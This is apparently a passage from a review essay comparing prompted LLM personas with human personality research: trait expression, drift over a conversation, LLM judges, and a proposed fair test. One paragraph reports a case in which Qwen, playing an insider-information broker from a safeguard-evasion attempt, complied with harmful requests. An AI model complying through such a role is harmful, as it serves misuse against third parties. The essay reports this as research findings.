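If h is the average activity during one reply, h·v / |v| is its position along that direction. A high value means the model is working much as it does when it is simply being the assistant.

When the researchers pushed a model's activity along this direction, away from the assistant end, the model took on roles more completely. For example, when told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience.

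In Gemma, "disorganized" was among the traits least like the default assistant, while "methodical" and "conscientious" were among the closest. In Qwen, "impulsive" was among the least like it. This suggests that a model playing someone with severe ADHD has to depart from its default character on the very traits that the observer form scores. If so, a tidy, patient persona should hardly fade, because it is already close to that default.

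However, in the study's main tests of drift, the models had no persona prompt and so no assigned traits. They talked to a simulated user for up to 15 turns. Conversations about code kept them near the assistant end, while those about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own consciousness moved them away from it. So these tests show models drifting away from their default character, rather than from an assigned persona back to it.

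In one case in the paper, behaviour did change in the expected direction. Qwen, playing a broker of insider information, began far from the assistant end and complied with harmful requests. Requests for explanations and practical advice then brought it back, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. This was a single conversation, and the role came from an attempt to get round the model's safety training.

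Lu and colleagues also found that the latest user message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the position of a model's next reply, but little of the change from the previous reply. This fits the scripted conversations rather well, since a question about sitting through a lecture would call up the persona again each time. It fits a slow return to the assistant less well, because a friend's sympathetic questions are not the kind of message that brought the broker back.

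Nobody has yet measured both the model's position and its observer scores in one conversation. Llama 3.3 70B would be the obvious model to start with, because it appears in both studies and its high personas lost 4.8 points. If its position moved steadily towards the assistant end as observer scores fell, the explanation would be much stronger. If its position did not change, the character would be fading for some other reason. The flat self-reports are already weak evidence against a complete return to the default, since high personas still rated themselves 28.4 at turn 18, well above the models' self-rating of about 15 with no persona.

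### Whether people fade too

People with ADHD and those who observe them also disagree. In *The Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale (ASRS)*, students with ADHD rated their symptoms higher than their partners or other close contacts did, just as the personas rated themselves above their observers. The students' ratings correlated .46 with their contacts' ratings. In *ADHD and associated psychopathology in older adults in a German community sample*, the correlation between self-ratings and observers' ratings was .39 on the ADHD index. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD) in Adulthood* (Mörstedt et al., 2015) found agreement of only .22 between the diagnoses suggested by self-ratings and those suggested by informants' ratings.

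The German averages of 47.9 for self and 46.2 for observer must be standardised scores, because they are above the index's maximum of 36. If each form has its own norms, the two averages will be similar even when people and observers use the raw scale quite differently, so they would not contradict the nine-point gap in the high personas.

So a gap between self-report and observers' ratings is ordinary. It is harder to find a human parallel for a gap that widens steadily within one conversation, and none of these studies looked for one. In people, the gap usually narrows as observers get to know someone, since friends' ratings agree with a person's self-report much better than strangers' do, although this takes months rather than minutes. Someone who really struggles to keep their attention on a conversation would presumably also struggle more towards the end of it.

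People who are only acting a trait may be a closer comparison, since they tire of it and forget. The September reminders suggest that a persona can do something like forgetting too, even with its instructions still in the context.

It may also be that anyone would score lower as the chat went on. A woman with ADHD who was asked about her day might begin with the missed bus and the lost keys, then spend the next ten minutes on a quarrel with a colleague. Her symptoms would be the same throughout, but a judge who read only the later messages would find fewer of them. Researchers could check this by having adults with ADHD hold the same typed conversation with the same neutral partner and scoring it in blocks. If their scores also dropped by a fifth between the third reply and the ninth, the January result would mostly reflect how such conversations go.

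## The same assigned trait in different roles and styles

The speaker's task can also make a trait hard to see. A curious persona has less to be curious about when selling a microwave than when chatting with a friend. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same traits in several roles and styles of speaking to see how much each mattered.

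The prompt either specified no trait or set one of the Big Five high, for example with "artistic, curious, imaginative" for openness. The model played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. It was told to be as emotional as possible, told to be as rational as possible, or given no style instruction. The team ran each of the 54 combinations of trait, role and style 20 times in English and 20 times in Japanese, for 1,080 dialogues per language. Each dialogue lasted ten turns, and the other speaker had a role but no assigned trait or style. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored all five traits from 1 to 5. The prompt limited replies to 40 words, so a persona had little chance to show extraversion by talking more.

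### Shares of the variation

Nagao and colleagues report their results as ω² (omega squared), the share of all the variation in scores that a factor accounts for:

ω² = (SS_factor − df × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

SS_total is the sum of every score's squared distance from the overall average, and SS_factor is the part of that sum due to differences between the factor's groups. MS_error is the variance among dialogues with identical prompts. The subtraction removes the small differences between groups that chance would produce even if the factor had no effect. For a single factor, df is the number of groups minus one.

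The table covers the English dialogues with no set style. "Assigned trait" compares personas that had the trait in their prompt with personas that had no trait at all. "Trait × role" is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the trait prompt differed between roles.

| Trait | Assigned trait | Role | Trait × role | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .25 | .42 | .12 | .20 |
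| Conscientiousness | .13 | .17 | .20 | .49 |
| Extraversion | .29 | .24 | .00 | .47 |
| Agreeableness | .05 | .08 | .02 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .03 | .01 | .03 |

The role affected openness scores more than the trait prompt did. Judging by the published test statistics, the prompt still raised those scores by about 2.3 standard deviations, measured against the spread among dialogues with identical prompts. When the team kept every persona in the chat role and varied the style, the trait's share of the variance rose to .73. That share therefore depends on what else the researchers chose to vary, much as a correlation depends on how far apart they set the trait levels.

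Style had its largest effects on conscientiousness and agreeableness. In the chat role, style explained .64 of the variation in conscientiousness, while the trait prompt explained .07. For agreeableness, the figures were .45 and .10.

Two published dialogues show how this happens. In both, the model played a woman called Alice with no assigned trait, and a friend asked what she wanted to talk about. In the rational style, Alice soon ranked the friend's tasks by deadline and set two checkpoints for Monday. In the emotional style, she said that she felt invisible and that nobody would notice if she disappeared, and the friend asked whether she was thinking of hurting herself. The prompt hadn't mentioned anxiety or loneliness. The emotional style clearly raised neuroticism scores in English, though less so in Japanese.

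### Little room to be nicer

Agreeableness probably changed so little because GPT-5.2 is already agreeable. The judge's criteria for the trait were "cooperative, supportive, polite, empathetic". Developers train assistants to behave much this way, so a persona described as "kind" and "sympathetic" adds little.

The results from the 500 chatbots support this explanation. Agreeableness showed clearly in them, but half of the prompts for that trait were at the disagreeable end, and a chatbot can be much less agreeable than it is by default. Nagao and colleagues assigned only high levels, so their study can't show how a cold or careless persona would fare in these roles.

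However, default agreeableness can't have been at the very top of the scale, because the emotional style raised it further. The adjectives may limit the effect more than the scale does, since they mostly describe what the model already does. The agreeableness scores are also less certain than those for the other traits. When a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored the English dialogues, its agreeableness ratings correlated only .50 with Gemini's, compared with .76 to .90 for the other traits. No human raters checked either judge.

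Neuroticism had the opposite starting point because the default assistant is calm, so an anxious persona stands out at once. In the chat role, every persona with a neurotic prompt scored the maximum of 5 in all three styles. This ceiling would hide any extra anxiety the emotional style produced.

### Behind the shop counter

The team also mapped the personas' average scores on all five traits, placing similar profiles close together. In the salesperson role, all the personas except the neurotic one clustered fairly tightly, so an imaginative salesperson and a sympathetic one evidently came across as much the same.

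The job itself may explain this, because someone selling a microwave has to ask about size and budget, compare models and stay polite, whatever their personality. Even with no assigned trait, GPT-5.2 seemed more conscientious and less open in the two shop roles than in casual chat. The topic changed along with the role, though, so a salesperson making small talk might have shown more personality. Among the 500 chatbots, some traits were also easier to see in some jobs than in others.

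Psychologists call a similar idea about people situational strength. A strong situation makes it obvious what to do, while a weak one leaves people to decide for themselves. Cautious and reckless drivers both stop at a red light, but they may differ at an amber one. Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, in *A Review and synthesis of situational strength in the organizational sciences*, identify four sources of strength: clear expectations, consistent expectations, limits on people's freedom to act, and consequences for getting it wrong. The salesperson prompt mainly supplied clear expectations, since it named the job and what the customer had come to buy.

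The idea dates largely to Mischel, and for decades psychologists trusted it more than the evidence justified. Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, traced it to its origins and found a gap between the claim and the evidence. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) were more positive, noting that many studies support it, but they also thought psychologists often took it for granted.

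The best test so far is *Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of data from 25,670 people in social dilemmas, which are games where individual and group interests conflict. The team set out its hypothesis and methods in advance. Strong situations reduced the differences in how much people cooperated, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for cooperation in games, but it doesn't establish the same effect for friendliness or curiosity in conversation.

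Differences between people can also shrink while their order stays the same. Suppose three personas average 4.8, 4.0 and 3.2 for openness while chatting, and 3.4, 3.2 and 3.0 while selling. The gaps are a quarter of their former size, but the order hasn't changed. A customer who met each salesperson once would struggle to tell which was most open, because chance differences between conversations could easily exceed 0.2 points.

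### Five roles in one student's life

People's traits vary with their roles too. In *Trait Self and True Self* (1997), Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues asked 193 University of Rochester students to rate themselves on 40 adjectives in each of five roles: student, employee, son or daughter, friend, and romantic partner. Their average extraversion rating, on a scale from 1 to 8, was 5.4 as students and 6.4 as friends. They were also most neurotic as students, most conscientious as employees and most open as romantic partners. The published conscientiousness totals are higher than the nine listed adjectives allow, so they are safe to use only for ranking the roles. A second study of 116 students gave almost the same pattern.

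The students largely kept their rank order, however. Sheldon and colleagues treated the five roles like five items on a questionnaire and calculated Cronbach's alpha for each trait. It ranged from .82 to .92 across the two studies. If α is the alpha for five roles, the average correlation between any two of them is

ρ = α / (5 − 4α)

This gives values of .48 to .70. A student who was more extraverted than most other students when with friends was usually also more extraverted than most at work, though nearly everyone was livelier with friends.

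These figures probably overstate how consistently the students behaved. Each student rated all five roles in one session using the same adjectives, and may have had a general self-image in mind throughout. Hartshorne and May found much lower correlations when they recorded what children did, although they compared single acts rather than general impressions of a role.

By the human standard, a persona can be less imaginative when serving customers at a counter than when chatting, as long as it is still more imaginative than other personas doing the same job.

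### Whether personas keep their order

The published shares allow a partial test of this. Let g be how much higher, on average, personas with the trait in their prompt score in a given role than personas with no assigned trait. The assigned trait's share is proportional to the square of the average g, and the interaction's share to the variance of g across the three roles. None of three numbers can be more than √2 standard deviations below their average, so if the interaction's share is less than half the trait's share, g must be positive in every role.

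Extraversion and neuroticism pass this test easily. Openness passes narrowly, since .12 is just under half of .25. So for these traits, the persona with the trait scored higher on average than the one without it in all three roles. The shares for agreeableness are too small to judge.

Conscientiousness fails because its interaction share (.20) is larger than its trait share (.13). Either a single role accounted for more than four-fifths of the total gap, or the "organized, reliable" persona scored below the default in at least one role, but we can't tell which from the shares alone.

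Even a pass is a modest result, because it ranks only two personas. Sheldon's correlations are based on well over a hundred people at many levels of each trait. The other four trait personas can't be added to the ranking, because their prompts didn't specify openness. Nagao and colleagues can therefore show that a trait prompt usually still has an effect when the role changes, but not that personas keep their order as well as people do.

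The experiment by Han, Kwon and Gratch, which compared small talk with refund disputes, included low trait levels as well as high ones. It also had personas try to agree with a partner on which artworks to save from a burning museum. Agreeable personas reached agreement in 90 per cent of the museum dialogues and disagreeable ones in 70 per cent. In the refund dispute, the figures were 20 and 0 per cent. Both rates were 70 points lower in the dispute, but the gap between them was still 20 points. This is similar to the pattern among the students, who were all livelier with friends.

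Extraverted personas agreed more often than introverted ones over the artworks (80 versus 40 per cent), but less often over the refund (10 versus 20 per cent). Every percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten dialogues per condition, so the refund difference may come from a single dialogue.

Some of the personas' language hardly changed with the situation. Positive-emotion words made up about 10.3 per cent of agreeable personas' speech and 4.6 per cent of disagreeable personas', whether they were making small talk, demanding a refund or comforting someone. A kind person would presumably sound less cheerful in a dispute over money. A persona can therefore differ from humans by being too consistent, and that consistency would score as a success on a test of rank order.

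*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether many personas kept the same rank order on personal values, such as tradition and benevolence, when the conversation topic changed. Models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. Each persona chatted briefly about a topic such as chess or grammar, then answered a questionnaire on its values. The researchers correlated the personas' rank order after one topic with their order after another. The highest correlations were .43 for the fictional characters and .50 for the real people. Among young people whom other researchers followed for two to eight years, the correlations were .57 and .66.

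Newer models do much better. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B both reach .81 on the Flowers team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which uses a similar test with longer and more varied conversations. Their score is above the .48 to .70 for students in different roles, the closer human comparison because the students' ratings were not years apart. But the Flowers team varied what the personas talked about, not the job they were doing, and famous people such as Joan of Arc and Elvis differ more in their values than students in one psychology course differ in their traits.

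The leaderboard also ranks personas by their questionnaire answers, which have followed persona prompts more closely than behaviour has in most of the experiments so far. Kovač and colleagues tested some choices with their older models, such as how many coins a character would give a beggar. The order of the characters was less stable there, with a best correlation of .31, and only .16 for deciding whether to steal a lost bag.

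## Putting people and personas on one scale

Experiments on prompted personas have produced correlations from about −.5 to more than .9. The table lists ten of these experiments, each with the closest human figure. Some correlations are rough conversions from percentages or shares of variance.

| Study | Link | Behaviour | Pooled per persona | Judge | Persona result (r) | Nearest human figure (r) |
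|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Self-report to expressed trait | Status updates | Up to 500 updates | Trained software | .67 | .38, trained text model |
| Li and colleagues, *BIG5-CHAT* | Assigned to expressed trait | Finishing a Facebook post | One post | Trained classifier | About .18 | .20 to .40, single acts |
| Zou and colleagues | Self-report to expressed trait | Conversation with a job to do | One conversation | One partner | .20 (extraversion) to .58 (agreeableness) | .22 and .09, one stranger |
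| Huang and Hadfi | Self-report to expressed trait | Everyday scenes | Five dialogues | Two readers, averaged | .79 (extraversion) | .22, one stranger |
| Cho and colleagues | Assigned to expressed trait | Ten-turn dialogue | One dialogue | People comparing two personas | About .67 | .34 to .53, students acting a trait |
| *The Personality Illusion* | Assigned to expressed trait | Changing an answer to a dilemma | One run | Fixed score | About 0 to .16 | None |
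| *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* | Self-report to behaviour, in separate conversations | Honesty and conformity tasks | One run | Fixed score | .38 and .09 | .47, intentions and behaviour |
| Shah and colleagues | Self-report to expressed trait | Agreeing with a user's opinion | Thousands of replies | Key-word software | −.48 to .87, by model | .40 to .60, averaged behaviour |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Self-report to expressed trait | Describing a workday | One description | Three LLM judges, averaged | About .90 | .39 to .46, ADHD ratings by close contacts |
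| *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* | Assigned to expressed trait | Ten-turn dialogue | One dialogue | One LLM judge | About .22 (agreeableness) to .96 (neuroticism) | .34 to .53, students acting a trait |

Two rows show .67, but the results aren't equivalent, because one pools hundreds of status updates and the other rests on a single dialogue. We can't interpret a gap between the last two columns until we know how much of it the design of the studies would produce on its own.

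### Extreme personas and average people

Most people are near the middle of a trait, while researchers often put personas at the ends. Suppose that behaviour rises in a straight line with the trait, and that everything else affecting behaviour (the noise) varies equally at every trait level. Then r²/(1 − r²) is the variance in behaviour due to the trait, divided by the variance due to noise. If the trait levels are spread u times as widely, the trait's variance grows by u² and the noise stays the same. Solving for the new correlation gives

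r′ = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

This is the standard psychometric correction for a difference in range. It would raise the correlation of .38 that trained software achieves with people to .63 at u = 2 and .72 at u = 2.5. At u = 2.2 it gives .67, the figure for status updates, even though the link between trait and writing has not changed.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* lists standard deviations for people on a five-point scale, from .66 for openness to .90 for extraversion. For the status-update personas, GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 to 4.90 over the nine assigned levels. If it rose in even steps, its standard deviation was about 1.25, so u was about 1.4 (1.25/.90).

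But only a fifth of those personas had an assigned level of extraversion, and the .67 covers all of them. Even if the other four-fifths varied as much as people do, u would be only about 1.1 for extraversion. It would be about 1.2 for openness, on which people vary least, if the scores there covered a similar range. Those values of u would raise .38 to between .41 and .44. So spread could in principle have produced the .67, but it probably explains little of it. The pooling of hundreds of updates and the instruction to show the persona's character are more likely explanations.

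Spread matters much more for the chatbots that people talked to in Zou and colleagues' study. Among the 100 chatbots with a given trait in their prompt, self-reports were 2.0 to 2.7 times as spread out as people's. Replacing u with 1/u in the formula gives an estimate of what the correlations would be if the chatbots varied only as much as people do.

| Trait | Assigned trait and partner's rating | u | Same link at human spread | Person's self-report and one stranger's rating |
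|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .77 | 2.3 | .46 | .09 |
| Neuroticism | .46 | 2.2 | .23 | .08 |
| Extraversion | .39 | 2.0 | .20 | .22 |
| Conscientiousness | .28 | 2.5 | .11 | .13 |
| Openness | .28 | 2.7 | .11 | .12 |

The chatbots end up almost exactly level with people on three traits. The data are too imprecise to establish such a close match, since each uncorrected figure below .5 has a margin of error of nearly .2. But regression slopes, which don't depend on spread, give much the same answer. The chatbots' ratings rose by .20 points per point of self-report for extraversion, .16 for conscientiousness and .13 for openness. The human slopes are about equal to the correlations in the last column, as long as strangers' ratings vary about as much as self-reports.

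The correction makes assumptions that these data can't fully support. The chatbots were only at the two extremes, so nobody can check whether the link is a straight line. The correction also assumes constant noise, but in job interviews, partners' ratings of disagreeable chatbots had a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 0.65 for agreeable ones. Finally, it treats a 4.9 from GPT-4o as the same amount of a trait as a 4.9 from a person, which researchers who study whether questionnaires work in models would dispute.

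Too little spread in scores also distorts a comparison. When GPT-5 filled in the questionnaire 20 times with no persona, its scores had standard deviations of .16 to .37, mostly about a quarter of the human ones. At that ratio (u = .25), a human correlation of .25 shrinks to .06. This shrinkage alone could hide a link as strong as the human one in studies that rerun a model without a persona.

### Pooling replies and pooling situations

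Averaging raises a correlation most when single replies are noisy, so it can change which traits seem possible to assign. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, differences between dialogues with identical prompts accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in agreeableness scores, but only 3 per cent for neuroticism. Averaging 20 dialogues per persona before calculating the correlations would have raised the one for agreeableness from about .22 to .51, and the one for neuroticism only from .96 to .98. A reader who saw only the correlations without averaging would think agreeableness was nearly impossible to assign.

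Persona studies and human studies also average over different things. Someone who rates their own behaviour for a fortnight does so across many situations, such as work, lunch and family quarrels. Five hundred status updates generated from one prompt all come from the same situation. Averaging them cancels out chance differences between replies, but not the effect of the task. A pooled persona score can therefore be very precise and still be a poor guide to how the persona would behave in another kind of conversation.

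It isn't always clear how many ratings a study pooled. Zou and colleagues write that they aggregated ratings across chatbots with the same personality configuration. But the ratings behind their published correlations vary about as much as individual ratings do (a standard deviation of .78 for extraversion), so the correlations seem to use ratings from one partner per chatbot.

### How well LLM judges read people

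Several rows of the table depend on an LLM judge. We can test such a judge on real people by comparing the traits it infers from their words with the traits they report.

The results vary widely. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek, on 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation between the models' personality scores and people's self-reports was .27. The models scored each transcript similarly each time, so they were consistent but not accurate. A persona study that reports only how well its judge agrees with itself, or with a second LLM judge, could have the same problem.

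In October 2026, the same team returned to 518 of these people in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 mini was again weak and inconsistent when they simply asked it for scores. GPT-4.1 mini did far better after they trained it on 80 per cent of the interviews and the matching self-reports. In the better of two runs, its scores for the remaining people correlated .72 with self-reported conscientiousness and .63 with self-reported agreeableness.

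Those people's scores varied unusually widely, though, with a standard deviation of 1.30 for conscientiousness, compared with .73 in the human figures used above. With the ordinary spread, the two correlations would be about .50 and .46. The interviewees also came from five groups, including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year students. If the groups differed in their traits, the model could have scored well partly by recognising which group each person belonged to.

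*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that models did worst without any training on the task. Most persona studies use models without such training as judges.

Language models not trained for the task can do better than this with other material. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven models scored people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better, and the average of the seven models agreed best.

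In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) reported correlations of .38 to .58 after 20 short chats, with four questions aimed at each trait. The study had only 33 participants, so the true correlation behind the .38 could be close to zero.

The topic of conversation may matter as much as the model judging it. In an experiment with 566 people, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, varied the instructions to a GPT-4 chatbot and then had GPT-4 estimate each user's traits from the transcript. The average correlation with self-reports was .44 when the chatbot had been told to find out the user's Big Five traits, .22 when it had been told to get acquainted, and .12 when it was a plain helpful assistant. The average for human strangers is .13. Huang and Hadfi's scenes, which a model wrote to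 bring out character, resemble the Big Five condition, while a chatbot planning someone's holiday is closer to the plain assistant.

LLM judges can also rank people roughly correctly while getting their trait levels wrong. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, had 374 people look at a picture and say aloud which character was most like them. An LLM that scored them directly rated disagreeable and careless people too favourably, and very neurotic people as calmer than they said they were. If a judge with that bias rated an anxious persona, part of the persona's apparent failure to act anxious would be the judge's error. Even the study's best method, which added training on questionnaire scores, averaged a correlation of only .26.

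According to *LEX-EC* (2026), earlier studies found that models' trait ratings agree less with self-reports than with ratings by individual people. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) found that ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures correlated .76 to .87 with the pooled ratings of 600 people, although the model may just have learned what people write about celebrities. An LLM judge is therefore better at estimating how others see someone than how that person would describe themselves. This makes it useful to a developer who wants to know how a chatbot comes across, but less suitable for a comparison with human trait-behaviour correlations, which are based on self-reports.

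### A shared idea of what a trait looks like

A persona and its judge may agree because both draw on the same stereotype, such as that of an irresponsible person. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested how closely one model's associations between traits match people's in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*.

The human data are volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as joyful to miserable. Two scales count as close if the same characters score high on both. For the model data, Qwen 2.5-7B wrote responses in the role of characters from each end of a scale. The model's average internal activity at one end minus its average at the other gives a direction for that scale, and two scales count as close if their directions are similar. Across 385 scales, closeness in the human ratings correlated at .77 with closeness in the model.

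The prompts named well-known characters, so human opinions of those characters might have influenced the result. On the 220 scales where the team could make the comparison, leaving the names out lowered the correlation from .78 to .64. So most of the correlation didn't depend on the names.

This could inflate scores for personas. A model that associates kindness with dependability will tend to write a kind persona that also sounds dependable, and a judge with the same association will score it higher on both traits. Geng and colleagues studied one small model, and only when it was writing rather than judging, so this mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated.

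Replacing the LLM judge with a person wouldn't remove the problem. The match in the study is with human impressions, so human readers presumably hold the same stereotypes and would reward the same persona. Human raters protect only against biases specific to models. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues warn that LLM judges may agree because of such biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main criterion for a similar reason, with 151 people rating a sample of 300 responses.

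Little evidence so far suggests that LLM judges detect traits in personas that people miss. Cho's human raters identified the right persona more often than the LLM judges did. Five psychologists gave ADHD personas scores similar to the LLM judges' scores. For 100 of Qwen's responses, Geng's human annotators agreed with one another 76 per cent of the time about which end of the scale a response showed, and the LLM judge agreed with them 73 per cent of the time.

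I think the more likely explanation for very high persona scores is that personas display traits in the way any reader would expect. Real people are harder to read because they can be both anxious and talkative, or kind and unreliable, and they rarely make their traits obvious.

### One prompt behind both measurements

Serapio-García and colleagues used status updates partly to rule out common method bias, where two questionnaires agree only because both are questionnaires. A writing task changes the method, but the source stays the same because the same persona description is in the input both times.

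The ADHD personas are an example of how little an overall correlation can reveal in that situation. Their correlation of .90 is based on the assumption that self-reports and observer scores are unrelated among personas with the same assigned level. If the two were perfectly related within each level, the correlation would rise only to about .98. If they were perfectly opposed within each level, so that the personas with the highest self-reports always looked least distractible, it would still be about .82. The range is this narrow because nearly all of the correlation comes from the three descriptions that the researchers wrote.

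People's questionnaire answers and behaviour also have common sources, including upbringing, mood and self-image, but people don't read a description of themselves before each measurement. When a person's answers in March predict, even weakly, how much they talk in May, something about the person must have lasted, and psychologists call it a trait. With a persona, the prompt may be the only thing that lasted. Agreement between its self-report and its speech shows that the model interpreted the same text in similar ways on two occasions, which is useful to know but isn't evidence of a disposition.

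To find one, researchers would have to compare personas that have identical prompts, including biographies, and differ only in the model or its training.

### Differences of size and of kind

When the spread of persona traits is adjusted to match the spread among people, people judge extraversion, conscientiousness and openness in a working chatbot about as accurately as strangers judge them in each other. Before the adjustment, the results for those traits differ in size, mostly because the prompts are extreme. The .67 for status updates is still well above the human .38 after the adjustment, and nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap comes from pooling and how much from the instruction to show character.

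Agreeableness is harder to explain away. Its corrected correlation is .46, about five times the figure for human strangers, and the correlation for neuroticism is nearly three times the human figure. The judges aren't the reason, because LLMs judging real people tend to find extraversion the easiest trait. Yang and Li found this, as did Matšenas and colleagues, who also found that agreeableness was the hardest. So personas and people seem to differ in kind, with different traits showing in each. But the contrast may only be between instructed and uninstructed behaviour, since a person told to be extremely unkind might be just as easy to read.

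The fading of a character within one conversation also remains after the corrections. The researchers compared the same personas, with the same spread and the same judges, early and late in the conversation, so these design differences cannot have caused the drop. Whether the drop is specific to models is unknown, because no study has scored people in the same way.

The third possible difference of kind is that models often change only their self-reports when told to act a trait. People given the same instruction also change their behaviour. But the main evidence about models is the moral dilemma in *The Personality Illusion*, and one task with no human group is not enough to establish the difference.

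### A fair test

A better comparison would start with real people's trait scores. Researchers would recruit several hundred adults, measure all five traits, and write one persona to match each person's profile. The personas would then vary as much as real people do, and most would be unremarkable. The prompts should avoid the questionnaire's vocabulary. They could describe trait levels by comparison with other people, for example "livelier in company than about 70 per cent of adults", because models handle extreme adjectives better than moderate ones.

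The questionnaire half of this already looks feasible. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 received real people's personality scores and filled in questionnaires as those people. Its answers correlated above .90 with theirs but were more consistent than real people's answers. How it would behave in conversation is still an open question.

People and personas would hold the same typed conversations with the same partner. These might include getting acquainted, planning a trip and arguing over a refund, so that some situations bring out traits and others constrain them. Participants would complete the questionnaire in a separate session, and the model's input during the conversations would include no record of it, because a model's answers about itself can act as instructions.

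People in a third group would each be given someone else's profile to act out. They would fill in the questionnaire twice, once as themselves and once in character. Without this group, any difference between people and personas could arise just because the personas were following an instruction.

Human raters would score the transcripts without knowing the speakers' trait levels or groups. They would often guess that a speaker was a model, so the researchers should ask for these guesses and check whether they affect the ratings. Having at least two raters per transcript would show how much of the noise in the scores comes from the raters. LLM judges could score the same transcripts, which would show whether they find traits easier to read in personas than in people. Scoring each conversation in blocks would test whether traits fade as it goes on, in all three groups.

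With about 325 speakers in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of .20 from one of .40. They should also report slopes, which would reveal whether a persona keeps its rank but shows only a fraction of its assigned trait. If personas behaved like the actors and both differed from the people being themselves, the instruction would be the likely cause. If the personas' traits faded or appeared only in their self-reports, and neither happened with the actors, the difference would come from the models.
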